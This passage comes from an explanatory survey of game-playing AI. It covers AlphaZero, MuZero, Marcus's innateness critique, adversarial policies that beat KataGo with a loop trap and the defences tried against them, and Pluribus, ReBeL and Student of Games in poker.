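| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% won |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% won |

If a draw counts as half a point, AlphaZero's score against Stockfish fell from 64% in the first match to 57% in the rematch. By the Elo formula, its lead fell from about 100 points to about 50. Part of the drop may come from the longer thinking time, since stronger play in chess tends to produce more draws. The early conditions probably favored AlphaZero, but it was still clearly the better player in the rematch. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, a stored library of good first moves. AlphaZero beat Stockfish even when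 it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. But the two programs still ran on different hardware, so we can't tell from the matches how much of AlphaZero's advantage came from its algorithm and how much from its chips.

The Go result shows that AlphaZero did not need the symmetries. But its opponent was the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and DeepMind did not report a match against the much stronger version trained for 40 days.

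### MuZero: search without the rules

AlphaZero's search still relied on an exact simulator for the position after each move, the legal replies and the result of a finished game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced it with three functions, all learned by neural networks:

- The representation function *h* turns what the program has observed, such as the recent board positions, into a block of numbers called the hidden state.
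- The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

To evaluate a move and a reply in Go, MuZero applies *h* to the current position, then *g* with the move, then *g* again with the reply, and finally *f* to the resulting hidden state. It never checks what the board would look like after those moves. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the board, because DeepMind trained the functions only to predict the quantities that the search uses.

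For training, the program takes a position from one of its games, along with the next five actions it actually played. It applies *g* five times with those actions and compares its predictions at each step with what happened. The loss adds up the errors over the steps *k* = 0 to 5:

*l* = Σ [ *l*ʳ(*u*ₖ, *r*ₖ) + *l*ᵛ(*z*ₖ, *v*ₖ) + *l*ᵖ(*π*ₖ, *p*ₖ) ] + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The value and policy terms have the same roles as in AlphaZero. The new term compares the predicted reward *r* with the observed reward *u*. The team left this term out for board games, which have no reward before the final result. In video games that award points during play, the value target *z* combines the points from the next few steps with the search's estimate of the points that will follow.

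MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with both using 800 simulations per move. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 third-generation TPUs for MuZero's self-play and 16 for its training. MuZero's learned model still worked well in searches far longer than those used in training. In Go, MuZero played as well as AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator, even when DeepMind raised the thinking time from 0.1 to 10 seconds per move.

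Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as playing "without any knowledge of the game rules", but this is true only when it searches beyond the current position. In the millions of practice games, a simulator applied the real rules to determine the position after each move and the winner. It also gave MuZero the list of legal moves at each turn. Anyone using the method where no simulator exists would have to gather the practice in the real world.

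### Atari

DeepMind also trained MuZero on 57 video games for the Atari 2600 console. For these games, its input was the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions. The team reports each score as (program − random) / (human − random), which puts random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%.

| Game | Random | Human | MuZero | On the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 243,401 | 3,659% |
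| Breakout | 1.7 | 30 | 864 | 2,999% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 | 22% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −101% |

MuZero's median score over the 57 games was 2,041%, a record at the time, and it beat the previous best program, R2D2, in 42 of them. But it did worse than the human tester in six games. It did worse than random play in Skiing, and it never learned to score in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to complete a long series of correct actions before scoring.

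Each game again had its own network, trained for about 12 hours on 20 billion frames. At 60 frames per second, that is more than ten years of continuous play. A variant that reused old games more thoroughly needed 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median of 731%. The best earlier program trained on the same number of frames had reached 431%.

Searching during play helped much less in Atari than in Go. Scores stopped rising at about 100 simulations per move, and the network did well even when it chose actions with almost no search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that search helped less because the learned model was less accurate for Atari.

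### How much was still built in

DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which treats the abilities of any person or program as the product of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have a minimal learning rule and get everything else from experience.

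DeepMind's programmers wrote the tree search for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, chose their convolutional layers, and supplied the rules and the layout of the board. Marcus contrasts this with DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, which had no tree search and received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick movements. He suspected that the Atari program would fail at Go. If so, AlphaGo owed part of its strength to what people had built in, and its success was evidence for innate structure, contrary to DeepMind's account.

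One of his examples doesn't hold for AlphaZero. He argues that DeepMind relied on human knowledge of chess when it left the board symmetries out of the chess experiments, but AlphaZero ignored the symmetries in Go too, and beat AlphaGo Zero without them. His other examples stand, and the AlphaZero preprint itself lists most of them as domain knowledge.

MuZero, which came almost two years later, is a good test of the argument because Marcus had predicted that a program able to handle both Atari games without prior knowledge and board games with built-in rules would probably need more innate machinery than either existing system. MuZero handled both, and its search needed less knowledge of the rules, but it needed more elaborate algorithms, including the learned model and a way to handle rewards of any size. The prediction was half right because, in Marcus's terms, DeepMind reduced the innate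 knowledge and added to the innate algorithms.

Some details of the design also still depended on human knowledge of particular games. In chess, DeepMind extended MuZero's input from the last 8 board positions to the last 100 so that it could predict draws correctly, a change that required knowing the drawing rules. The team also designed a separate encoding of moves for each board game and ran fewer simulations in Atari than in board games.

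The tree search, which Marcus considered the most important built-in part, remained in all three programs. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that programs without planning were still far behind the best in chess and Go. When they replaced MuZero's search-based training with a standard method without search, the program learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. These results support Marcus's view that search is valuable, but they don't show that a network could never learn to do something equivalent by itself.

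MuZero does less to answer Marcus's complaint about flexibility. A person who knows Go can play on a board of another size, lose on purpose, or count the black stones, all without retraining. People can pick up the rules of a new game in minutes and carry over some of what they learned from old ones. MuZero can learn how a new game works, which Marcus said its predecessors could not do, but it needs a new network and an enormous amount of practice. DeepMind conceded a similar point about AI in general in its 2018 announcement, saying that systems that are superb at specific skills often fail at slightly modified tasks.

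Marcus concluded that AlphaZero's success justified optimism only about similar games, meaning those with two players, perfect information, strictly opposed interests and no element of chance. MuZero extended the range to single-player games with rewards during play. Its model still assumed that each action has one definite outcome, and MuZero did not cover poker, so playing both Go and poker required other algorithms.

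### What AlphaZero's network learned about chess

AlphaZero trained without human games, but it independently found many of the chess openings that people play. Silver and colleagues looked at the 12 most common human openings in an online database and found that AlphaZero had discovered and frequently played all of them during training. In shogi, it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other.

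*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) looks at the order in which this knowledge appeared. The researchers took measurements on the network and also asked Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, to compare versions of AlphaZero from early in training. They gave him 100 games from each of three pairings: 16,000 training steps against 32,000, 32,000 against 64,000, and 64,000 against 128,000. Kramnik thought the earliest version valued the pieces only crudely and misjudged exchanges in complicated positions. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw the most improvement in how it judged king safety in unbalanced positions. Human beginners also usually learn the value of the pieces before subtler matters. But Kramnik was interpreting the games, and the researchers treat his opinions as hypotheses. A program can play as if it understood king safety even if nothing in its network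 closely matches the human idea.

AlphaZero also played differently from people. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who analysed thousands of its games, said it put less value on material than players usually do and gave up pieces early for advantages that came much later. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn such ideas. They developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that appeared to go beyond human knowledge, and chose positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters studied these positions, and all four got better at solving them.

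The study included only four players, and their improvement on selected positions may not translate into more wins. Still, the result suggests that AlphaZero had learned some things that people could understand and use, even though AlphaZero itself could use them only to play chess.

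## How superhuman Go programs were beaten by weak players

The matches in the previous sections measured average strength, meaning how often a program wins against the opponents it normally meets. Worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent most able to beat it, and the two can differ greatly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against one of the strongest Go programs in the world, even though beginners could beat their program.

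### KataGo and the opponent trained to beat it

They attacked KataGo, a free, open-source program that David Wu released in 2019. It learns and chooses moves much as AlphaZero does, with additions such as hand-designed input features. The version they attacked, from June 2022, took at least 15,881 GPU-days to train (one GPU-day is one V100 graphics chip running for a day). Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with more than about 128 simulations per move.

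The attacking program, called the adversary, used a much smaller network that started from random weights. It differed from AlphaZero in three ways:

1. It played its practice games against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. It was learning to beat KataGo, not to copy it.
2. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it asked KataGo's network for a move. An ordinary search would have assumed that the opponent thinks as the searcher does.
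3. It met weak early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, then the strongest with more and more search. Against the full program from the start it would have lost nearly every game and learned little.

The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It took one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board. KataGo treated those stones as dead and passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones, so it lost. Human players would have agreed to remove the stones, but KataGo had trained under these rules, and the team had switched off its options for human-style scoring. After only 20 GPU-days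 of training, the adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It did badly when KataGo used even a modest amount of search, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped it.

### The loop

The team then repeated the attack against a version of KataGo with the passing rule. The second attack took 2,223 GPU-days, 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself, and produced a far more serious exploit.

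Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. The adversary first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game.

In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. Its opponent began surrounding the ring at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved it until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

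Wu's explanation is that the network evaluates a group by passing information along its stones. In a ring, the information comes back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties again and rate the group as very safe. This is still a hypothesis, but the ring clearly triggers the error. The researchers compared pairs of positions in which changing one stone broke the ring, and KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically even though the score was almost the same and the best move was unchanged.

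Apart from its wins against KataGo, the adversary is a very weak Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on the KGS server it had a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. It gives up most of the board to build its trap, and a human opponent wins by saving the ring. It also had to model its human opponents as if they were KataGo, which probably weakened its play against them. So the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they place every player on a single scale.

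### More search helps, but not enough

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary ran only 600 simulations per move throughout. The last two rates come from small samples and could be off by more than ten percentage points, but the decline fits the team's other tests. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a good home computer, so this much search is not a practical defence.

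Search fails here because it relies on the network to evaluate the positions at the edge of the tree. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, search corrects the error only by following the right line all the way to the capture. The team took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight. But an adversary trained against deeper search set longer traps, with an average of 8.4 moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture, up from 6.4. In five positions from games KataGo had played with a million simulations, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

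### Other programs, and wins by hand

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat such programs, and the adversary chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, did much better. He studied the adversary's games and then played the attack himself, with no computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on KGS at the time, a KataGo bot that the team had not set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone, and he beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 simulations per move. Pelrine is not a weak player, but he is nowhere near good enough to beat these programs by ordinary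 play. Wang and colleagues call him a Go expert, while *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) calls him an amateur. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, which is not open-source.

### Three defences

Wu began to train KataGo against the attack in December 2022. He hand-picked positions with rings, and 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from them. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 simulations. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations.

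Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The last column of the table compares the computing used to train each attacker, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train the program it attacked.

| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing |
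|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same | Loop | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | Loop | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Loop | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, final attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same | Loop, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | Loop, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
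| Different network type | Loop | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the project, explains the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then tries to recapture, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its input marks the moves the rule makes illegal. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest loop attack to KataGo's training, after which the gift attack's win rate fell to 0% and the loop attack's to 3%. A new loop attack, trained for another 293 GPU-days, then beat the improved program.

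For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. Each new KataGo learned to beat all the earlier attackers when allowed a little search. To test the final KataGo fairly, they trained an attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the training gave some protection. The drawbacks were that finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, and that the final KataGo lost 66% of its games to the original, undefended one.

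The third defence tested whether convolutional networks caused the weakness, since all the programs known to be vulnerable probably used them. These networks pass information between neighbouring points, which fits Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 simulations, and it won two of three games against professionals. It was still vulnerable to the loop, and even the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 simulations. This is good evidence that convolution is not the only cause. However, the transformer had much less training than KataGo, and its attacker used more computing than it did, so little can be inferred about how much computing an attack on a stronger transformer would need.

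The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing that same month, so whether those do better is an open question. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) still cites the win rate of over 97%, but that figure was measured against the 2022 network, not later ones. These tests suggest that training can stop any particular attack with little compute, but none of the defences stopped the next attack.

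### Why self-play missed it

A perfect equilibrium player could not lose this way, because it is guaranteed to at least break even against every opponent, including one that plays absurd moves. KataGo averaged about −0.95 against the adversary at 4,096 simulations, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1.

In an idealised kind of self-play, each player repeatedly works out the best possible reply to everything the opponent has done so far, and play converges on an equilibrium. KataGo's self-play instead makes the network a little better against itself, using only the positions that come up in those games.

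Rings rarely come up, because a player who tries to set this trap falls far behind and normally loses. In self-play, both sides also misjudge rings in the same way. A copy of KataGo that could capture a ring evaluates it as safe, so its search spends little time on the capturing moves. The ring then survives, which appears to confirm the evaluation. The network can therefore keep getting stronger against itself without correcting the error. Tseng and colleagues similarly suspect that playing only an identical opponent discourages exploration. Training an adversary against the frozen KataGo avoided this problem because the adversary didn't have to share KataGo's evaluation of rings.

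The attack therefore qualifies the earlier claim that superhuman programs came from trying to approximate an equilibrium. KataGo's training may aim at an equilibrium, but beating every human does not prove that a program is close to one.

### Did the programs lack a concept that beginners have?

One reading is that KataGo never understood what it means for a group to be safe. A beginner who has learned to count liberties can do so for a group of any shape, but KataGo's judgment worked on the shapes common in its training and failed on rings. The defences support this reading better than the original attack does. Tseng and colleagues showed the networks many rings, but the networks lost again when the ring's size or the stones inside it changed slightly. People find all these variations about equally easy to handle. Go programs also struggle with ladders, a simple chase across the board that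 is often the first tactic a beginner learns. Wu fixed this in KataGo by adding a hand-written ladder checker.

Defenders of the programs can reply that the attacker had unusual access. It could play a million games against a fixed version of KataGo while consulting a copy of its network, which nobody can do against a human professional. That access made the flaw easier to find. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it. But the access has much less bearing on how serious the flaw is, because Pelrine didn't need it once he knew the trick.

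The programs are still superhuman on average despite their losses in these experiments, just as AlphaGo was still a strong player after losing one game to Lee Sedol.

People have blind spots too, and a patient enough attacker might find a strange way to beat a top professional. Nobody can run that experiment, so comparing people with programs in this way is partly guesswork. As a fairer test, Tseng and colleagues propose considering whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the critical moment, would reliably avoid the program's mistake. In their attacks, an amateur almost always would. A professional who lost to a trick like this would also be on guard in the next game, whereas KataGo, like AlphaGo, doesn't learn during play and can lose the same way again.

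The evidence supports a fairly narrow version of the first reading. KataGo has learned a great deal about Go, but it did not learn the general rule that beginners use to tell when a group is safe. Its results against strong players did not reveal this gap. More training might still close it. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks could make a Go program fully robust, if someone finds a more efficient way to produce them.

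## Pluribus: superhuman six-player poker

KataGo's training could leave a large gap in its play because few opponents looked for one. In poker, a predictable player loses money quickly, so researchers tried to compute equilibrium strategies directly, with algorithms quite different from AlphaZero's. In July 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm announced that their program Pluribus had beaten elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most widely played form of poker.

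### Two-player poker before Pluribus

Two programs reached a high level at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017. DeepStack, from a team led from the University of Alberta, played at the level of human experts. Libratus, by Brown and Sandholm, beat four top professionals. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives its margin as 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, the measure poker players usually use. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

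The equilibrium guarantee for two-player games does not extend to six players. Libratus searched only when the rest of the hand was short enough to work through to the end, and the work this takes grows exponentially with the number of players.

### Grouping bets and hands

The last betting round of hold'em has about 2.4 billion strategically different combinations of private and shared cards, and a player can choose among thousands of bet sizes. No program can learn a separate rule for every case, so Brown and Sandholm trained Pluribus on a simplified game, a step that poker researchers call abstraction.

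Brown and Sandholm first limited the bet sizes Pluribus considers, since betting $201 instead of $200 makes little difference. At each decision, it considers between one and 14 raise sizes, all fractions of the pot. They picked these sizes by hand from those that earlier versions of the program had often used, according to the supplement to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019).

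They also grouped similar hands. In the first betting round, Pluribus distinguishes all 169 kinds of starting hand. In each later round, it sorts all combinations of cards into 200 groups and plays every hand in a group the same way. For example, a straight (five cards in sequence) ending in a ten may share a group with one ending in a nine. In the second round, the average group contains 6,434 combinations.

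### Learning from regret

Brown and Sandholm call the strategy for this simplified game the blueprint. They computed it before any match, using a form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The program starts by playing at random against copies of itself. After each practice hand, it reviews one player's decisions and works out how much better or worse each available action would have done, a difference called the action's regret. The program adds up the regrets over all its practice hands and chooses actions with higher totals more often.

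Rock-paper-scissors shows how one update works, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Suppose the program plays rock and loses to paper. Rock scored −1, while paper would have scored 0 and scissors +1. The regrets are therefore 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The next strategy gives each action *a* a probability in proportion to its total regret *R*(*a*):

*σ*(*a*) = *R*⁺(*a*) / Σ *R*⁺(*b*)

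The sum runs over all actions *b*, and the plus sign means that negative totals count as zero. If no total is positive, the program picks an action at random. The three regrets add up to 3, so the program next plays rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

Suppose the opponent now plays rock. Paper would score +1, rock 0 and scissors −1, so the program's mixed strategy scores 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average. CFR subtracts this average from each action's score and adds the result to that action's total, so rock gains 1/3, paper gains 4/3 and scissors loses 2/3. The next strategy is 1/12 rock, 7/12 paper and 1/3 scissors.

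The strategy may keep shifting like this and never settle. But if both players follow the rule, each player's average strategy over all the rounds approaches the equilibrium of one third for each action.

In poker, CFR makes this comparison at every decision in a hand. "Counterfactual" refers to the play that would have followed the actions not taken. The program can simulate that play because it controls all six seats and knows the strategy each one uses. In any two-player zero-sum game, CFR's average strategy converges on an equilibrium. With six players, CFR guarantees only that, in the long run, the program does as well in its practice games as the best single fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents.

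Brown and Sandholm sped up the training in two ways. They gave less weight to the early hands, in which the program played almost at random. This way, the first of 100 rounds of practice contributes 1/5,050 of the total instead of 1/100. After the first 200 minutes, they also had the program skip most actions with extremely negative regret in 95% of rounds. They estimate that the weighting made training about three times as fast and that skipping actions made it about twice as fast.

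### Search when cards are hidden

The blueprint is coarse, so Pluribus relies on it mainly in the first betting round. From the second round on, it searches for a better strategy for the hand in progress. The search treats the current round's cards in full detail and groups hands only for later rounds. If an opponent makes a bet that is not in its model, Pluribus adds the bet and searches again.

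The search used in chess programs would fail in poker. Brown and Sandholm show why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which Player 1 chooses first but hides the choice from Player 2. A chess program playing as Player 1 would look one move ahead and evaluate each resulting position assuming both sides play well from there. In equilibrium, Player 2 plays each action one third of the time, so rock, paper and scissors all average zero for Player 1. The search therefore rates the three moves equally and may choose rock every time, in which case Player 2 could switch to paper and win every game.

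In chess, a position's value doesn't depend on how likely the player was to reach it, but in this game the value of having played rock depends on how often Player 1 plays it, so no single number is correct.

DeepStack handled this problem with a value function that took into account what each player could believe about the other's cards. To train it, the developers had to solve huge numbers of practice situations in advance. Pluribus uses a cheaper method. At the point where its search stops, each player still in the hand, including Pluribus itself, chooses among four strategies for the rest of the hand:

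- the blueprint;
- the blueprint with the probability of folding multiplied by five;
- the blueprint with the probability of calling (matching the current bet) multiplied by five;
- the blueprint with the probabilities of raising multiplied by five.

The program then rescales the probabilities so they add to 100%. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time in some situation, the second strategy folds about 56% of the time. The search treats the choice among the four strategies as one more move in the game and solves for it with CFR.

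The same fix works in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the search lets Player 2 choose among four strategies: the equilibrium strategy, always rock, always paper and always scissors. Always playing rock is now worth −1 to Player 1, because Player 2 can choose always paper. Only playing each move one third of the time still averages zero, so the search finds that strategy. Four variants of a poker strategy can't represent everything an opponent might do, but they make badly unbalanced strategies score worse in the search.

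Brown and Sandholm consider this way of stopping the search early the most important improvement in Pluribus, and they think it reduced the computing and memory needed for six-player search by a factor of at least 100,000. Pluribus needs this method only early in a hand. Once the third betting round begins, or if only two players reach the second round, Pluribus searches to the end of the hand.

Pluribus also has to avoid betting so predictably that it reveals its cards. Before acting, it works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, out of 1,326 possible pairs of cards, and balances its play across them. It then acts on the pair it actually has.

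Pluribus estimates its opponents' cards from their bets by assuming they follow the strategy it would use in their place. Poker researchers call this unsafe search because the assumption may be wrong, and even in two-player poker the strategy it produces can be easy to exploit. Brown and Sandholm used it because it usually wins more in practice than the safe alternatives. To reduce the risk, they made each search start from the beginning of the current betting round, which allows for opponents having departed from the assumed strategy earlier in that round.

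### The two experiments

In the first experiment, five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, played against one copy of Pluribus for 12 days. Each had won more than $1 million at poker. They knew which player was the program, could take as long as they liked over each decision, and shared $50,000 according to their results. In the second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies received no information about who their opponents were, so they could not deliberately team up against the human.

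| | Five humans, one Pluribus | One human, five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pluribus's margin per hand, in thousandths of a big blind | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Standard error | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| Margin in big blinds per 100 hands | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| One-tailed *p* | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Two-tailed *p* | 0.056 | 0.028 |

The paper's main text gives the two margins as 48 and 32. Brown and Sandholm call the first a very high win rate for this form of poker, especially against such strong players.

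The reported *p*-values are one-tailed, so they give the probability of a result at least this good if Pluribus were only breaking even. A two-tailed test also counts equally large losses, which doubles *p*. On that test, the first result narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands to a win of 9.7. A one-tailed test is defensible, because the question was whether Pluribus was stronger than the humans. The second result is significant on either test. Combining the two results gives a two-tailed *p* of about 0.004, so Pluribus is unlikely to have just been lucky. These calculations treat the hands as independent, although the humans may have changed their play as they learned about the program.

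The first experiment doesn't show that Pluribus was better than each of the 13 professionals, because a player at a table of six can profit mainly from the weakest opponents. The professional who played the most hands finished ahead by 142 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 86), after a simpler correction for luck. That result is too uncertain to prove anything about this player, but some of the professionals may have been as good as Pluribus. The second experiment tests individuals more directly, because the human had no weaker humans to win from. Elias lost by 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 22). Ferguson lost by 25 (standard error 20), which could easily be chance.

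### Taking out the luck

Luck has such a large effect in no-limit poker that 10,000 hands would normally prove little. Brown and Sandholm therefore adjusted the results with AIVAT, which estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts that amount.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The last card has a 20% chance of completing Pluribus's hand. The program estimates that it will win $1,000 on average if the card completes the hand and lose $100 if it doesn't. Before the card appears, its position is worth 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 100 = $120. Suppose the card completes the hand and Pluribus wins $1,100. AIVAT subtracts the $1,000 that the program estimated after the card appeared and adds the $120 that it estimated before, for a score of $220. If the card misses and Pluribus loses $150, the score is −150 + 100 + 120 = $70. The adjustment reduces the gap between the two results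 from $1,250 to $150.

The adjustment doesn't favour Pluribus. It is −$880 in the first case, which has a 20% chance, and +$220 in the second, which has an 80% chance, so it averages exactly zero. The average would be zero with any estimates, because the probabilities of the cards are known exactly. Poor estimates just remove less of the luck. AIVAT makes the same correction for Pluribus's own random choices, but it can't for the humans' choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

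According to Brown and Sandholm, AIVAT reduces the variance by a factor of about nine, so the 10,000 hands were worth about 90,000 unadjusted ones. Luck still affected the result, since the professionals played 13 more hands than planned, and including them would have raised Pluribus's margin from 47.7 to 50.9.

### Cheap training and a fixed strategy

Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which Brown and Sandholm estimate would have cost about $144 at the cloud rates of the time. That figure covers a single training run and excludes the years of research and earlier versions of the program. During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors with no graphics chips, while AlphaGo needed large amounts of specialised hardware.

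The low cost shows that superhuman play in a complicated game does not always require an enormous computing budget. But Pluribus is weaker evidence for a general method because much of the saving came from knowledge of poker. People chose the bet sizes and the features for grouping hands. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, write that Pluribus would not have been feasible without optimisations that work only in poker. With these, the computation needed for a search depends on how many hands one player might hold, not on the far larger number of ways the cards might be distributed among all the players.

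Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents during the experiments, so it would win less money from weak players than it could by exploiting their habits. Brown and Sandholm say they chose this approach because a program that moves away from its balanced strategy to exploit someone can itself be exploited, and because existing methods need too many hands to learn an opponent's weaknesses.

A fixed strategy also gives opponents time to look for flaws. The professionals had 12 days and did not find a flaw large enough to make Pluribus lose. But 12 days of human play is a much milder test than KataGo faced. Weak players beat KataGo only after researchers had trained a program to attack it. Outsiders can't attack Pluribus in the same way, because Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode but kept the program private out of concern that people play poker for money.

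Some of Pluribus's habits interest poker players because it learned without any human games. Players generally advise against "limping", or entering a hand by just matching the big blind. Pluribus limped early in training but later stopped, except in the seat that has already paid half the big blind. Players also regard it as a mistake to "donk bet", or open a round with a bet after ending the previous one with a call, but Pluribus did this far more often than the professionals.

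### Success without a guarantee

Brown and Sandholm present Pluribus as evidence that self-play and search can work in large games with many players, even where no theorem guarantees it. How far this extends is unclear, because six-player poker may be an unusually easy case. Its players have few chances to cooperate, since the rules forbid collusion and players cannot make offers or promises. Strong players also fold most of their hands at the first opportunity, so the later rounds often involve only two people. From then on, one player's gain is the other's loss, much as in two-player poker.

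In Diplomacy, where players need allies, self-play without human data was not enough to produce a good partner for humans. Pluribus is therefore good evidence that methods from two-player games can work with more than two competitors, but weak evidence about games that require cooperation.

### One algorithm for Go and poker

AlphaZero played Go and Pluribus played poker, but neither method covered both kinds of game. In 2020, Brown and colleagues at Facebook introduced ReBeL, an attempt at a single algorithm for two-player zero-sum games with or without hidden information.

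ReBeL converts a game with hidden cards into one in which all players have the same information. Brown and colleagues explain this with a simple game in which each of two players gets one card from a deck of 52. In the converted version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each card they might have. The referee looks at the player's actual card and picks an action using the probabilities announced for that card. Both players hear the announcements, so they can work out the same probabilities for which card each player holds.

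A position in the converted game consists of the public information and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. Every player knows the whole position, so a program can learn a value function for these positions by self-play and search, roughly as AlphaZero does. Go has no hidden information, so the conversion leaves it unchanged, and ReBeL becomes an algorithm much like AlphaZero.

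ReBeL beat Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals against Libratus, by 16.5 big blinds per 100 hands over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 6.9. It used far less poker knowledge than earlier programs, although the team still limited it to nine actions at a time. Generating its training data took up to 128 machines with eight GPUs each. The team tested ReBeL only on poker and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, so the claim that it also covers Go rested on mathematics.

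DeepMind tested Student of Games on both kinds of game, using chess, Go, two-player hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly hidden fugitive around London. Its search, described in *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021), alternates between running CFR on a small tree of possible continuations and adding positions to the tree where play seems most likely to go.

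| Game | Opponent | Student of Games' result |
|---|---|---|
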